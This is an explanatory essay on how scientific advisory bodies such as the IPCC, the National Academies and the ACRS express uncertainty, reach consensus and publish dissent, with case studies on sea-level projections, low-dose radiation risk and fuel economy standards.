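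Between 210 and 247 authors assigned confidence levels to each of seven combinations of evidence and agreement. Their confidence rose with both ratings, slightly more with evidence than with agreement. They could decline to give a level. Under the note, authors should not give one when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but 88% did. They were answering an abstract question and might have been more careful with a real chapter, but the result suggests that many authors give a confidence level even when the ratings do not support one.

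In the survey, authors also gave the probabilities they associated with likelihood terms. For "likely" with high confidence, half of their ranges fell within the official 66–100%. For "likely" with medium confidence, only 18% did. The results for "very unlikely" were 42% with high confidence and 20% with medium confidence. This is a strict test, since an author who answered 60–90% for "likely" would fail even though the boundaries are fuzzy according to the note. Yet the drop from high to medium confidence is large. Authors gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, when the term came with medium confidence. They seem to have combined the two scales into a single probability, against the note's instructions, though moving a probability towards the middle is sensible when the model behind it is doubtful.

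Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), propose a stricter way to reach a rating. Michael Mastrandrea, lead author of the 2010 note, is one of them. They say confidence statements often depend on expert judgment instead of a process others could repeat. Their framework covers quantitative studies of what climate policies have achieved. Assessment authors would base their confidence on systematic reviews, which use a published method to search for all the relevant studies and appraise each one. If no such review exists, the framework offers intermediate steps.

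The proposal resembles work in medicine. *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, a related conference abstract, draws on GRADE, a health-research method for judging how much to trust a body of evidence.

 

GRADE typically considers five possible weaknesses: bias in the studies, conflicting results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and a tendency for journals to publish some results and not others. The IPCC background paper calls such methods complementary to the 2010 note. They could make ratings easier to check, but they need good reviews, and the paper says climate researchers still mostly write traditional literature reviews. This is harder to fix because as many new climate studies now appear each year as the first four IPCC assessments covered in total.

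### What readers hear

Even a well-chosen term can fail if readers understand it differently. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in different countries to translate the IPCC's likelihood terms into numbers. According to Kause and colleagues, people interpreted the terms in line with their existing beliefs, and it would be hard to standardise the meaning of a term such as "very likely" without printing its range beside it. Printing the numbers should make readers' answers vary less and drift less towards the middle of the scale. This would be easy to do, since the IPCC already has the numbers. Its reports usually define the terms only once, which doesn't help much when someone reads a single sentence in a newspaper.

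Numbers may not be enough, because a word can also affect what readers think of the scientists. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants, comparing "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility". "Unlikely" draws attention to the chance that something will not happen, while "a small possibility" draws attention to the chance that it will.

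In one experiment, 481 UK residents read that a scientist in a round-table discussion had described a certain rise in temperature as either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others and 22% thought the scientist agreed. Of those who read "a small possibility", 22% thought the scientist disagreed and 47% thought the scientist agreed. On average, readers put the chance at 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility", so they did not take "unlikely" to mean a smaller chance. When asked to pick an "unlikely" amount of sea level rise from a graph, 60% chose a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

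A further experiment, with 802 participants, attributed the forecasts to the IPCC. Readers estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree. The average was 42 when the IPCC said that warming was "unlikely" to reach 3°C and 59 when it said there was "a small probability" of this, a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average was 62 when the IPCC gave a "10–33% probability", but only 40 when it said that warming would "likely" not reach 3°C, so replacing "unlikely" with "likely" not did not help. The wording made no significant difference to how concerned readers felt.

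That last score for agreement raises a doubt about what the experiment measured. When asked how many scientists would agree, some readers may have counted those who expect 3°C of warming instead of those who accept the forecast. This would explain why both sentences that pointed away from 3°C scored low. This objection applies less to the round-table experiment, because participants were asked directly whether one scientist agreed with the others.

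The effect also varied greatly in size. In an experiment with 414 people, the positive wording raised perceived consensus by 1.17 standard deviations, a very large effect, for a forecast about temperature in Australia, but by only 0.21 for one about rainfall in Africa. In the last experiment, with 873 people, the effect on perceived consensus about temperature disappeared when the forecast assumed high emissions. The wording seemed to matter less when a forecast went beyond what readers already expected. The participants were members of the UK public, and officials who regularly use IPCC reports may respond differently.

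Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for outcomes that the evidence supports as real possibilities. They would keep "unlikely" for claims that should be set aside, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. This advice seems sensible for a panel warning of a rare accident. Printing "unlikely (0–33%)" might also help, but the IPCC experiment replaced the word with the number, so it does not show whether adding the number to the word would remove the impression of disagreement.

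This result is awkward for the IPCC because many readers use the likelihood scale to judge how many scientists agree, though it is meant to describe only how likely an outcome is. The summary also leaves out the rating of agreement that those readers needed.

### When agreement may be herding

Even readers who understood the agreement rating perfectly might doubt its value, because scientists can agree for reasons other than being right. They may have learned from the same teachers, worked with the same data or hesitated to contradict the people who review their grant applications. If so, a rating of "high agreement" may partly reflect conformity, which the IPCC would be treating as a reason for confidence.

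How much this matters depends on how often specialists would agree on something false. Suppose a reader initially gives a finding a 50% chance of being true. In one field, specialists would agree on it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so learning that they agree should raise the reader's estimate to 90%. In a second field, specialists follow one another more, and would agree on it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Their agreement should raise the estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, even though the finding would get the same "high agreement" rating in both fields.

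Defenders of the system can reply that the IPCC rates evidence separately, so agreement alone cannot support a finding. "Limited evidence, high agreement" also works as a warning that a view is more popular than the published research can explain. The explanation may be a good one, such as practical experience that nobody has written up, but a reader knows to ask for it. The survey by Kause and colleagues gives this reply some support. Agreement raised authors' confidence more when the evidence was robust than when it was weak, so they did not treat agreement as a full substitute for research.

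The reply is weaker when the herding has affected the evidence itself. Specialists who share a mistaken assumption may design similar studies, approve one another's methods and produce a large, consistent literature. The authors who rate that literature usually come from the same field. With the satellite temperature record, for example, any number of papers could have used the uncorrected readings and shared the same error. Counting papers would make this problem worse, and the extra weight the note gives to independent lines of evidence guards against it only if authors check where the data came from.

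Separate ratings also help only the readers who see them. Once a team has converted "limited evidence, high agreement" into "medium confidence", the summary no longer shows that the evidence is limited, and Janzwood's figures suggest that this usually happens. So the reply works for someone who reads the chapter but mostly fails for a minister who reads only the summary.

Low agreement is useful information, even if high agreement proves little. Dropping agreement altogether would remove the rating that showed the minister there were two explanations for the missing fish. It would also remove the temptation to judge a conclusion by how many experts accept it, which none of GRADE's five tests measures. Low agreement still needs careful interpretation, since a few persistent critics can make a field look more divided than it is. The definition in the 2011 paper helps a little, because it covers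 what kind of explanation supports a finding as well as how widely scientists accept it.

Herding can also occur among the authors. *Uncertainty* points out that another group of experts might judge the same literature differently, and that the IPCC generally does not assess this source of doubt. Following the advice to write down individual views first would help to measure it, at least within the team. If ten authors privately chose anything from "low" to "very high" confidence and then published "high", the spread would show readers how much the authors had disagreed, which the final rating would not. However, the note only suggests this step and does not ask authors to publish what they wrote.

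## Agreeing a text without hiding the dispute

Authors who disagree about a finding still have to publish one chapter together. They can argue until some of them change their minds, describe both views, or choose wording so vague that nobody objects. Vague wording is often the quickest option, but it may leave readers unaware of the dispute. The IPCC and the National Academies both discourage it, although they reach a joint text in very different ways.

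### Two routes to a joint text

IPCC authors revise their chapters at least twice. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, then governments and experts comment on the second. Governments also send written comments on the final draft of the summary before they meet to approve it. Under the IPCC's procedures, each chapter should have two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it. They check that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and advise on controversial points. Once the panel has accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what reviewers objected to and what the authors did about it.

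Lead authors must also record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus but that are "nonetheless scientifically or technically valid". If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors need to ensure that an annex to the report describes them. These rules are strong as written, but their effect depends largely on who decides that a view is valid. That decision falls mainly to the authors, and most of them presumably hold the consensus view.

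Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Their approval means that the summary is consistent with the chapters. If they reword it, the authors may have to change the chapters to match, and must list the changes in writing.

In one exchange at the 2021 meeting on physical science, quoted in *Uncertainty*, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement that humans had warmed the climate. India thought the certainty differed between the air, the sea and the land. The authors insisted that they were stating a fact. The delegates kept the certainty but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", which made the sentence more specific without weakening it. The Saudi objection did no harm to the text, though *Uncertainty* may be right to treat the many Saudi interventions on such wording partly as a way to slow the meeting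 down.

If delegates cannot agree, the IPCC's principles require the report to explain the differing views and, if a government asks, to record them. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a talk by the panel's chair, Jim Skea, gives some examples. The 2007 summary on cutting emissions stated that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity by 2030 at carbon prices of up to $50 a tonne. A footnote reads, "Austria could not agree with this statement." In the same summary, Tuvalu objected to a reference to "low costs" and cited the page of the full report where forest projects cost more once other uses of the land are counted. Tuvalu's footnote is far more useful because a reader can look up the page and judge the point, whereas Austria's shows only that one government objected.

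At the National Academies, a committee generally hears evidence in public but deliberates in private, and sponsors have no say over the draft. Members often write individual chapters, but the whole committee is the author. Under the Academies' current review guidelines, every member must be satisfied with the draft before it goes to anonymous reviewers, who consider whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they would have reached the same conclusions. One or two outside experts act as arbiters and examine the revised draft. All the members must then approve it again, after which only minor editorial corrections are allowed.

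The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report but never their comments. This privacy probably makes it easier for committee members to abandon a bad argument, and it keeps the sponsor from lobbying over a draft. But readers of a unanimous report can't tell whether the committee settled a dispute or just stopped mentioning it. A patient reader of an IPCC report can at least search the published comments.

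The National Academies guard against an empty consensus mainly by advising committee members. In their booklet, they tell members to strive for consensus, but not "at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions". Explaining why members disagree may be more valuable in the long run than unanimous conclusions too limited to clarify the issue. A committee divided over Antarctica's ice cliffs could unanimously write that "ice loss may contribute to future sea level rise", but coastal planners would learn nothing from it. It would do better to write that some members expect the cliffs to collapse and others do not, give the rise each group projects, and name the observations that would show which group is right. Every member could sign that too, because it describes the disagreement accurately.

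### What the 2007 sea-level ranges left out

The IPCC faced almost exactly this choice in its fourth assessment. Ice sheets raise sea level partly by melting and partly by flowing, as glaciers carry ice from the interior to the coast. If the glaciers speed up, the sea rises faster. In 2001 the IPCC had judged the West Antarctic ice sheet stable until 2100, and had given a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate in later centuries. Then, while the IPCC was preparing the fourth assessment, researchers observed parts of the ice sheet losing ice relatively quickly, which their models had not predicted.

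The 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18–38 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999, for the lowest of six emissions scenarios, and 26–59 centimetres for the highest. A heading in the table described these as ranges "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The ranges included ice loss through flow from Greenland and Antarctica at the recently observed rate, but left out any further acceleration because there was no agreed way to estimate it. The volume on impacts, IPCC (2007), likewise found no generally agreed basis for projecting how the ice sheets would change, particularly West Antarctica's. The summary warned that the top of each range would rise by another 10–20 centimetres if the ice flow grew in step with warming, and that larger values were possible.

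O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, traced the decision through interviews and IPCC documents. They found that new observations were the main cause, but that new writing teams, a new chapter structure and the IPCC's greater prominence also contributed. The lack of consensus did not oblige anyone to leave out the number, since other teams gave numbers despite disagreement. For climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, the team showed the full spread of plausible values with their probabilities. Even on the ice sheets, the working group on impacts gave a range for long-term sea-level rise and stated its confidence in it.

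O'Reilly and her colleagues judged that many readers remembered the figures and overlooked the caveat. This is plausible, though they did not survey readers. A planner who compared the 59 centimetres with the 88 at the top of the 2001 report's range could have concluded that the danger had shrunk, when in fact scientists had become less sure of the upper limit. Other readers drew the opposite conclusion. An article from Climate Central, a climate news and research organisation, presented the ranges as an underestimate and claimed that the scientists "simply left out the data to reach consensus". It contrasted them with studies from 2009 or earlier that projected 2.4–6.2 feet (about 0.7–1.9 metres) by 2100. The article overstated the omission, since the ranges did include ice loss at recent rates, but it was right that the most worrying part was missing.

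Judith Curry, a climate scientist and critic of the IPCC, reprinted long extracts from the study on her blog. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), she saw no misconduct but blamed overconfidence in 2001 and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed. She would have preferred the full range of plausible scenarios, including rough calculations, with some indication of how likely each was. Although Curry and Oppenheimer disagree about a good deal in climate science, the remedies she suggested here were similar to the study's.

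The 2021 report went some way towards this. For its highest main emissions scenario, it gave a "likely" sea-level rise of 63–101 centimetres by 2100, compared with 1995–2014. It also said, with "low confidence", that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. That higher figure drew on both a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and a structured survey of experts' probabilities. The report therefore showed the consequences of the cliff model, in wording that an author who doubted the model could still approve.

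The change of format does not fully explain the higher ranges, since the two reports also used different scenarios, baseline years and models. The new format is much more useful to someone building a sea wall, who can design for a 1-metre rise, leave room to raise the wall, and ask how much damage a 2-metre rise would do.

She still can't tell how much to spend on the extra height, because the higher figure has no stated probability. Up to a third of the probability could lie outside a "likely" range, and the term alone doesn't show how much of that lies near 2 metres. She may also misread "low confidence" as "unlikely", although the IPCC keeps the two scales separate. But she knows much more than a reader in 2007 who saw only the table.

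### Whether consensus makes panels too cautious

The 2007 omission led to a broader argument about whether panels should seek consensus at all. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the pursuit of consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, whose numerical estimates then stuck in policymakers' minds, while more extreme possibilities received too little attention. The paper acknowledged that consensus had been useful earlier, and credited a conclusion of the IPCC's first assessment with helping to bring about the negotiations for the UN climate convention. But it argued that by 2007 the basic science had enough credibility, and that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than another agreed statement.

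Oppenheimer, Oreskes and five co-authors developed the argument in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book about assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. In an accompanying article, three of them described how consensus can narrow a range. Suppose eight glaciologists expect the sea to rise by 0.6 to 1 metre, while four others think it could rise by 0.6 to 2 metres. All twelve accept the values from 0.6 to 1 metre, so a panel that reports only what everyone accepts will leave out the higher values, which a third of its members take seriously.

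Leaving out the values that some members reject reliably makes a panel's range too narrow, but it doesn't always make the panel understate danger. If the dispute were about how small sea-level rise might be, the same rule would remove the most reassuring figures and make the outlook seem worse. On ice sheets, the main dispute was about the high end, so the narrow range was also too low. The word "cautious" is ambiguous in this debate, because it can describe a scientist who avoids claiming too much or a city that prepares for more than it expects.

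*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, 2013) offers a different explanation. They reviewed comparisons of past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated some key changes more often than they had overestimated them. They suggested that scientists lean towards less alarming predictions because their profession values restraint, scepticism and moderation. If so, abolishing the consensus rule would only partly help, because the scientists' separate estimates would also be too low, and so would the average of those estimates.

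Oppenheimer is an author of all four works, including the study with O'Reilly, and all four draw on the ice-sheet case, so they provide less independent support than four unrelated studies would. The IPCC has also made errors that exaggerate the danger. One chapter of the same 2007 assessment gave a badly supported and far too early date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. The panel admitted in 2010 that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied. The error was in one paragraph of a 938-page volume, so it is weak evidence of the usual direction of error, but it shows that two rounds of review can miss an exaggeration.

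*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a 2008 letter in *Science*, defended the 2007 authors, calling it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the physical science group to understate the risk. The later interviews give this reply some support. According to the extracts on Curry's blog, none of the people whom O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach consensus. The authors had recognized their disagreement and stated it in the summary. Their mistake, if it was one, seems to have been requiring agreement before printing a number in the table. This is easier to correct than a culture of pressure would be, because a panel can decide in advance to publish competing estimates whenever its members cannot agree on one.

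The first argument for a joint text is that it has more authority than separate opinions. A minister who receives twelve opinions can choose the one that suits her, and so can her opponents. A government that has approved a summary line by line also finds it harder to reject later in UN climate negotiations. It can still distance itself from the summary, as the United States did in 2018 when it put on record that approving the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming did not mean endorsing all its findings. But delegates who have spent days on the wording have little reason to complain that scientists ignored them.

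Writing a joint text also forces experts to answer each other. A glaciologist writing alone can dismiss a rival model in a sentence. If she shares a chapter with its builder, she must find wording that he will accept, which usually means learning what he claims and why. Sometimes one of them turns out to be wrong, or they discover that they meant different things by "collapse". Separate statements would preserve their original opinions but might never prompt this exchange. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often such exchanges change anyone's mind. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022), a chapter from the same book as *Uncertainty*, notes that researchers have rarely studied systematically how the IPCC reaches consensus.

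The chapter also questions whether authority requires unanimity. Courts and parliaments reach binding decisions by majority, and people mostly accept them if the procedure was fair. Publishing a credible minority view might even increase trust by showing that the panel listened to it. And since similar experts can judge the same evidence differently, a panel that always agrees may deserve some suspicion. The chapter cites the philosopher Boaz Miller's test for when agreement is a sign of knowledge: the experts who agree should share standards of evidence, several lines of evidence should converge, and the experts should come from diverse backgrounds. In 2007, the evidence on the speed of West Antarctic ice loss clearly failed the second condition, because the models and the observations conflicted.

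A joint text need not contain a joint estimate, though much of this argument assumes that it must. The 2021 sea-level passage records agreement on the likely range, on the existence of a higher estimate and on how little support that estimate had. Colleagues still exchanged views, governments still approved the result, and the possibility of 2 metres stayed in. Describing a dispute takes more work than averaging the estimates, and a summary has room for only a few disputes, but it should include those where the disputed outcome could flood a city. The critics are right about the 2007 table, but their evidence supports changing what a consensus text may contain more than it supports giving up joint texts.

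### When 195 governments must agree on a date

That solution works only for findings. A report can give two estimates of sea level rise, but governments can't publish a volume both before and after the UN's global stocktake in 2028. They have to choose one date, and under the IPCC's usual practice all of them must accept it. The long dispute over the schedule of the seventh assessment is therefore mainly political, and a country can take either side without denying any scientific finding.

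Governments settled the schedules of the previous two assessments with little difficulty, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). This time, they agreed in January 2024 to publish the final synthesis in 2029 (Keating, *Q&A*, 2026), but could not agree when the three volumes before it should appear. At a meeting in Lima in October 2025, most countries wanted all three in time for the stocktake. A smaller but growing group, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wanted more time. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser", because poorer countries have fewer people to write and review the drafts. India argued that the stocktake was not the IPCC's business. Vanuatu, a small island state, feared that a delay would send countries into important negotiations without the latest science.

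Observers disagree about the blocking governments' motives. Lisa Schipper, an author of the previous assessment, told Carbon Brief that refusing to set a deadline was a tactic for playing down climate science. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who attended for the Quaker UN Office, thought the governments had genuine concerns about fairness in climate models. But she also suspected that some of their complaints about timing and staff were made for other reasons, which they would not give in public, since many poorer countries with even less capacity had not made the same complaints.

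A year later, in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven possible timetables to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists two that would finish the third volume in September or October 2028 and two that would finish it in February or July 2029. The closest 2028 and 2029 options were only four months apart, but the meeting settled neither the dates nor the budget. It left the panel in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported as a "serious funding crisis".

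The agreement on 4 December removed the immediate threat to the 2027 budget, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", in remarks to *Le Figaro* that Carbon Brief reported. He said work could continue, but under very difficult conditions. The IPCC has been planning one year at a time, which Skea had called the "worst option", and hundreds of unpaid authors still do not know when their work will end.

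Delay also favours one side. Skea warned in April 2026 that publishing all three volumes by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Countries have now put off that decision until March 2027. If he was right, the governments that wanted later publication have probably got it, without persuading the majority, simply because no agreement was reached in time. (An AI review panel that needed a unanimous report before a product could go on sale would give any single member the same power over the release date.)

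The risk grows quickly with the number of participants. Suppose each participant has a 99% chance of accepting a reasonable compromise, independently of the others. A committee of fifteen would then agree about 86% of the time (0.99^15), and the 89 countries represented in Lima about 41% of the time. Real governments negotiate and act in blocs, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why a rule that suits an Academies committee can deadlock a plenary.

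If consensus on a procedural matter proves impossible, the IPCC's principles state that the panel should decide under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for votes. In Lima, Antigua and Barbuda described the timetable as typically a procedural matter. But the panel must first judge that consensus is impossible, and so far it has kept deferring the decision instead. A vote could also make it much harder to approve the summaries, because the outvoted governments would still take part in the line-by-line approval.

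Countries also disagreed about how to record the dispute. In Lima, Saudi Arabia refused to approve the report of an earlier session because it used words indicating that a proposal had general support (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025, *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Germany and France wanted to attribute statements to named countries, but Saudi Arabia objected to that too. The panel postponed approving that report and the next one.

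## Publishing dissent

Germany and France wanted the IPCC's records to show which country had said what. At the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), members who reject part of a committee letter already sign their objections, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives them with the letter. The National Academies also publish signed dissents. The ACRS and the National Academies can therefore finish a report that some of their members refuse to endorse.

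### Voting and additional comments at the ACRS

Under the March 2026 bylaws of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a majority of the members present can make an ordinary decision, but a major decision needs a majority of the current membership, which is eight votes when all fifteen seats are filled. Eight members also make a quorum, so if only eight attend, five could settle an ordinary matter but a major one would need all eight. Any member may propose that a matter is major. If there is doubt, the chairman decides, and the committee can overrule him.

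The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards writes its letters in public session unless the law protects the material, so outsiders can hear the members argue over the wording. A member who disagrees with the conclusions must first make a good-faith effort to persuade the others. If that fails, the member may write "additional comments" and must send them to the staff by the Wednesday after the meeting. The staff circulate the comments so that colleagues can endorse them, then append them to the letter with the endorsers' names. In its 2021 bylaws, the committee also told dissenters to share their text as early as possible and gave colleagues until noon on Thursday to sign. Trying persuasion first gives the majority a chance to fix the letter. But a member who needs a new calculation to make the point may not have time to do it before the deadline.

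If the committee declines to write a letter and a member writes personally to the Commission instead, that member should tell the chairman and the executive director. The 2021 bylaws let colleagues add their names to such a report. The 2026 version omits this provision, and a warning from one engineer is easier to dismiss than the same warning from four. Members may also disagree with the committee in public, but "the right to disagree does not imply the right to reinterpret" its position.

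To decide how to respond to a dissent, an official needs to know which step of the majority's reasoning the dissenter rejects, what evidence would settle the point, and how the conclusion would change if the dissenter were right. Austria's footnote on nuclear power said only that Austria could not agree, so it gave officials none of this information.

### How safe a new reactor must be

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005) shows what additional comments can do. The NRC wanted new reactors to be safer than old ones, and its staff had proposed a minimum standard based on the agency's health objectives. These objectives limit the risk a plant adds for people nearby to a tiny fraction of the risks they already face. Most of the committee wanted to regulate the reactor itself more directly. They provisionally favoured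 limiting serious core damage to once in 100,000 years and a large release of radioactivity to once in a million years.

Dana Powers and John Sieber disagreed, writing that their colleagues should first have asked whether new plants needed a numerical limit at all. They argued that the health objectives were an "aiming point" and that nobody could yet calculate whether a plant met them, because risk analysts still treated fires, shutdowns and natural disasters very crudely. They feared that regulators would turn away a design much safer than today's because it fell just short of an extreme standard. They also pointed out that, under the majority's approach to sites, if the old reactors on a site already exceeded the health objectives, the owner could keep running them but could not add a safer one.

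The dissent is strong on the disputed step, and its point about old sites is hard to answer. It is weaker on consequences, because Powers and Sieber named no design that would fail the proposed limits, while the majority noted that the limits matched values used in certifying several advanced reactors. In its 2008 policy statement on advanced reactors, the NRC kept its expectation of greater safety without making those figures a legal minimum. That was closer to what the dissenters wanted, but it does not show that they persuaded anyone.

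The letter also contains an unsigned disagreement. "Some Committee members" wanted to apply the core damage limit to all the new reactors on a site together, while "other Committee members" wanted to apply it to each module. If the eight small modules of one proposed plant failed independently, a limit of once in 100,000 years for the whole plant would allow each module core damage only about once in 800,000 years. Applying the same limit to each module would allow core damage somewhere in the plant about once in 12,500 years. Putting both views in the main text worked well because the committee had not yet decided. Signed comments suit a member who disagrees with a decision and does not trust the majority to summarise the objection.

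### The shape of a curve

The National Academies tell the public that each committee member "has the right to issue a dissenting opinion". Members have seldom used that right more fully than in the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), usually called BEIR III after its committee on the biological effects of ionizing radiation.

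The Environmental Protection Agency wanted estimates of how many cancers small doses of radiation cause. Researchers had good evidence for large doses, above all from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At small doses, any extra cancers are too few to detect among the many that people would have developed anyway. The committee therefore had to extrapolate from large doses to small ones, where it had very little data, and its estimates depended mostly on the curve it chose.

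In the table, *E* is the number of extra cancers, *D* is the dose in rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), and *a* and *b* are constants. The figures are invented, on the assumption that a dose of 100 rads causes 1,000 extra cancers in some population and that the two parts of the mixed curve contribute equally at that dose.

| Curve | Formula | Extra cancers at 100 rads | Extra cancers at 10 rads | Who preferred it |
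|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *E* = *aD* | 1,000 | 100 | Edward Radford, for most cancers |
| Linear-quadratic | *E* = *aD* + *bD*² | 1,000 | 55 | Many of the members |
| Quadratic | *E* = *bD*² | 1,000 | 10 | Harald Rossi |

All three curves fit the evidence at 100 rads, but at 10 rads the highest estimate is ten times the lowest. Ten rads is roughly what a person receives from natural background radiation in a century.

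The Academies released a first version in May 1979. When Radford, the committee's chairman, presented its linear estimates to reporters, Rossi responded with a lower estimate and said that other members were beginning to accept it. The Academies then learned that a significant number of members thought the cancer section did not reflect the range of opinion, and stopped distributing the report. Seven members, not including Radford or Rossi, rewrote the section. The final version came out in July 1980. In its cover letter, Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that releasing the earlier text might have created a "false impression of a clear consensus where none exists".

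The new version based its preferred estimates on the linear-quadratic curve and used the other two as upper and lower limits. It estimated that a single dose of 10 rads would raise cancer deaths by 0.5–1.4%. If 160,000 people in a million would otherwise die of cancer, that means about 800 to 2,240 extra deaths. Radford and Rossi both refused to endorse the report, Radford because he thought its estimates were too low and Rossi because he thought many of them were too high.

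Radford's dissent runs to 28 pages and includes his own estimates. He expected 10 rads to cause 2,600–8,800 cancers per million males exposed and 5,500–16,200 per million females. He counted all cases, while the committee's figure covered only deaths, so the estimates are not directly comparable. He defended counting cases partly on the grounds that thyroid cancer seldom kills and death certificates often miss breast cancer.

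Radford objected mainly to the rewriting group's use of leukaemia data to set the balance between *a* and *b* for every kind of cancer. He accepted a curved line for leukaemia, which doctors associate with visible damage to chromosomes. Such damage usually takes two breaks, so the risk could reasonably rise partly with the square of the dose. He saw no such reason for a curve for solid tumours, which are far more numerous. "The leukemia tail is still wagging the radiogenic cancer dog," he wrote. He also objected that the group had passed over the two cities' tumour registries, which he thought fitted a straight line.

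Radford conceded that the survivor data were too imprecise to decide between the curves. He estimated that only about a third of the eventual extra cancers had appeared by 1974, so a longer follow-up would help. But even a lifetime of follow-up would never show a significant overall excess among the Nagasaki survivors who had received about 11 rads, because there were too few of them. An agency could learn from this that the survivor study was worth continuing to fund, but that it should not wait for the study to show a significant overall excess in that group.

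Rossi relied more on experiments with cells and animals. In most of them, the effect rose faster than the dose, so a straight line drawn from data at several hundred rads would exaggerate the harm at ten. He plotted all cancer deaths in the two cities and argued that no excess was detectable at Nagasaki below about 300 rads. He also complained that the report still printed the linear estimates, because cautious regulators would probably adopt the highest figures. That complaint was about how regulators behave, so cancer research could not settle it.

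The Academies printed both statements without reviewing or editing them. Radford's attacked Rossi's graph for making no allowance for age, although the Nagasaki survivors were younger than those in Hiroshima, and for including years too early for most radiation-induced tumours to have appeared. Rossi had written that correcting for age would change little, and an outside reviewer could have asked him to make the correction and check. Publishing dissent unedited prevents a majority from softening its critics' words, but it leaves readers to judge the technical dispute themselves.

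Later evidence favoured Radford on the main point. In the 1980s, physicists recalculated the survivors' doses and found far fewer neutrons at Hiroshima than either man had assumed, which undermined much of the comparison between the cities. The National Research Council's 1990 report on the same subject used a linear curve for solid cancers and a linear-quadratic one for leukaemia, as Radford had wanted. It estimated about 8,000 extra deaths per million people from a single dose equivalent to 10 rads, several times the figure the 1980 committee had preferred. The new doses, longer follow-up and different methods of projecting lifetime risk contributed to the increase.

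The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*, published in 2006, kept the same pair of curves. It estimated that a dose of this size would cause cancer in about one person in 100, or 10,000 in a million, which is within the range Radford had published for women and slightly above his range for men. It also reduced its linear estimates by a third for low doses, so Rossi's argument about curvature still had some influence.

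Some scientists still reject the linear model at low doses, and the NRC's 2026 proposal on radiation limits has made the dispute more important. The physicist Jan Beyea suggests that planners use the linear model but widen the uncertainty range below about 10 rads to cover the rival hypotheses, so that they can act while acknowledging that the dispute is unresolved.

### Lighter cars and road deaths

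In 2002, members of a National Research Council committee on fuel economy standards disagreed about how the standards had affected traffic deaths. Carmakers had met the standards of the 1970s and 1980s partly by making cars lighter and smaller, and the majority concluded that this had probably caused an extra 1,300 to 2,600 deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, replied that the uncertainty was much greater than this range implied and that the fuel economy effort might have had no effect on deaths.

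Greene and Keller argued that deaths would not necessarily rise if all cars became lighter together. In a collision, extra weight protects the people in the heavier car but endangers those in the lighter one, so a driver who buys a heavier car may gain safety at someone else's expense. They also doubted that the available statistics could separate the effect of a car's weight from the effects of its size, design and driver.

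Researchers later tested parts of this. In 2012 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published an analysis that tried to hold vehicle size constant. The agency found that removing 100 pounds from the lighter cars raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 1.6%, but it found no statistically significant effect for other vehicles. The economists Antonio Bento, Kevin Gillingham and Kevin Roth estimated in 2017 that the standards had reduced deaths overall, because the benefit of a lighter fleet outweighed the harm from a wider spread of weights.

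These studies suggest that the majority's range was too narrow, since it excluded both zero and a benefit. They do not prove that the effect in 1993 was zero, and the 2012 result gives the majority some support for small cars. But an official who had read only the majority's estimate would have had no reason to consider that the effect might be zero or beneficial. The dissent was useful even without its own estimate of deaths, because it explained why the majority might have the sign wrong.

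### Disputes that more data cannot settle

Some dissents concern a definition or a value judgment. The National Academy of Sciences' *Minority Statement* (1992), attached to a report on scientific integrity, objected to the report's definition of misconduct. The dissenters did not want the government to intervene over sloppiness, incompetence or disputes about authorship. No experiment could show whether they were right, but the statement was specific enough to act on because it listed the kinds of conduct they would leave to scientists and asked for an established way to respond to allegations.

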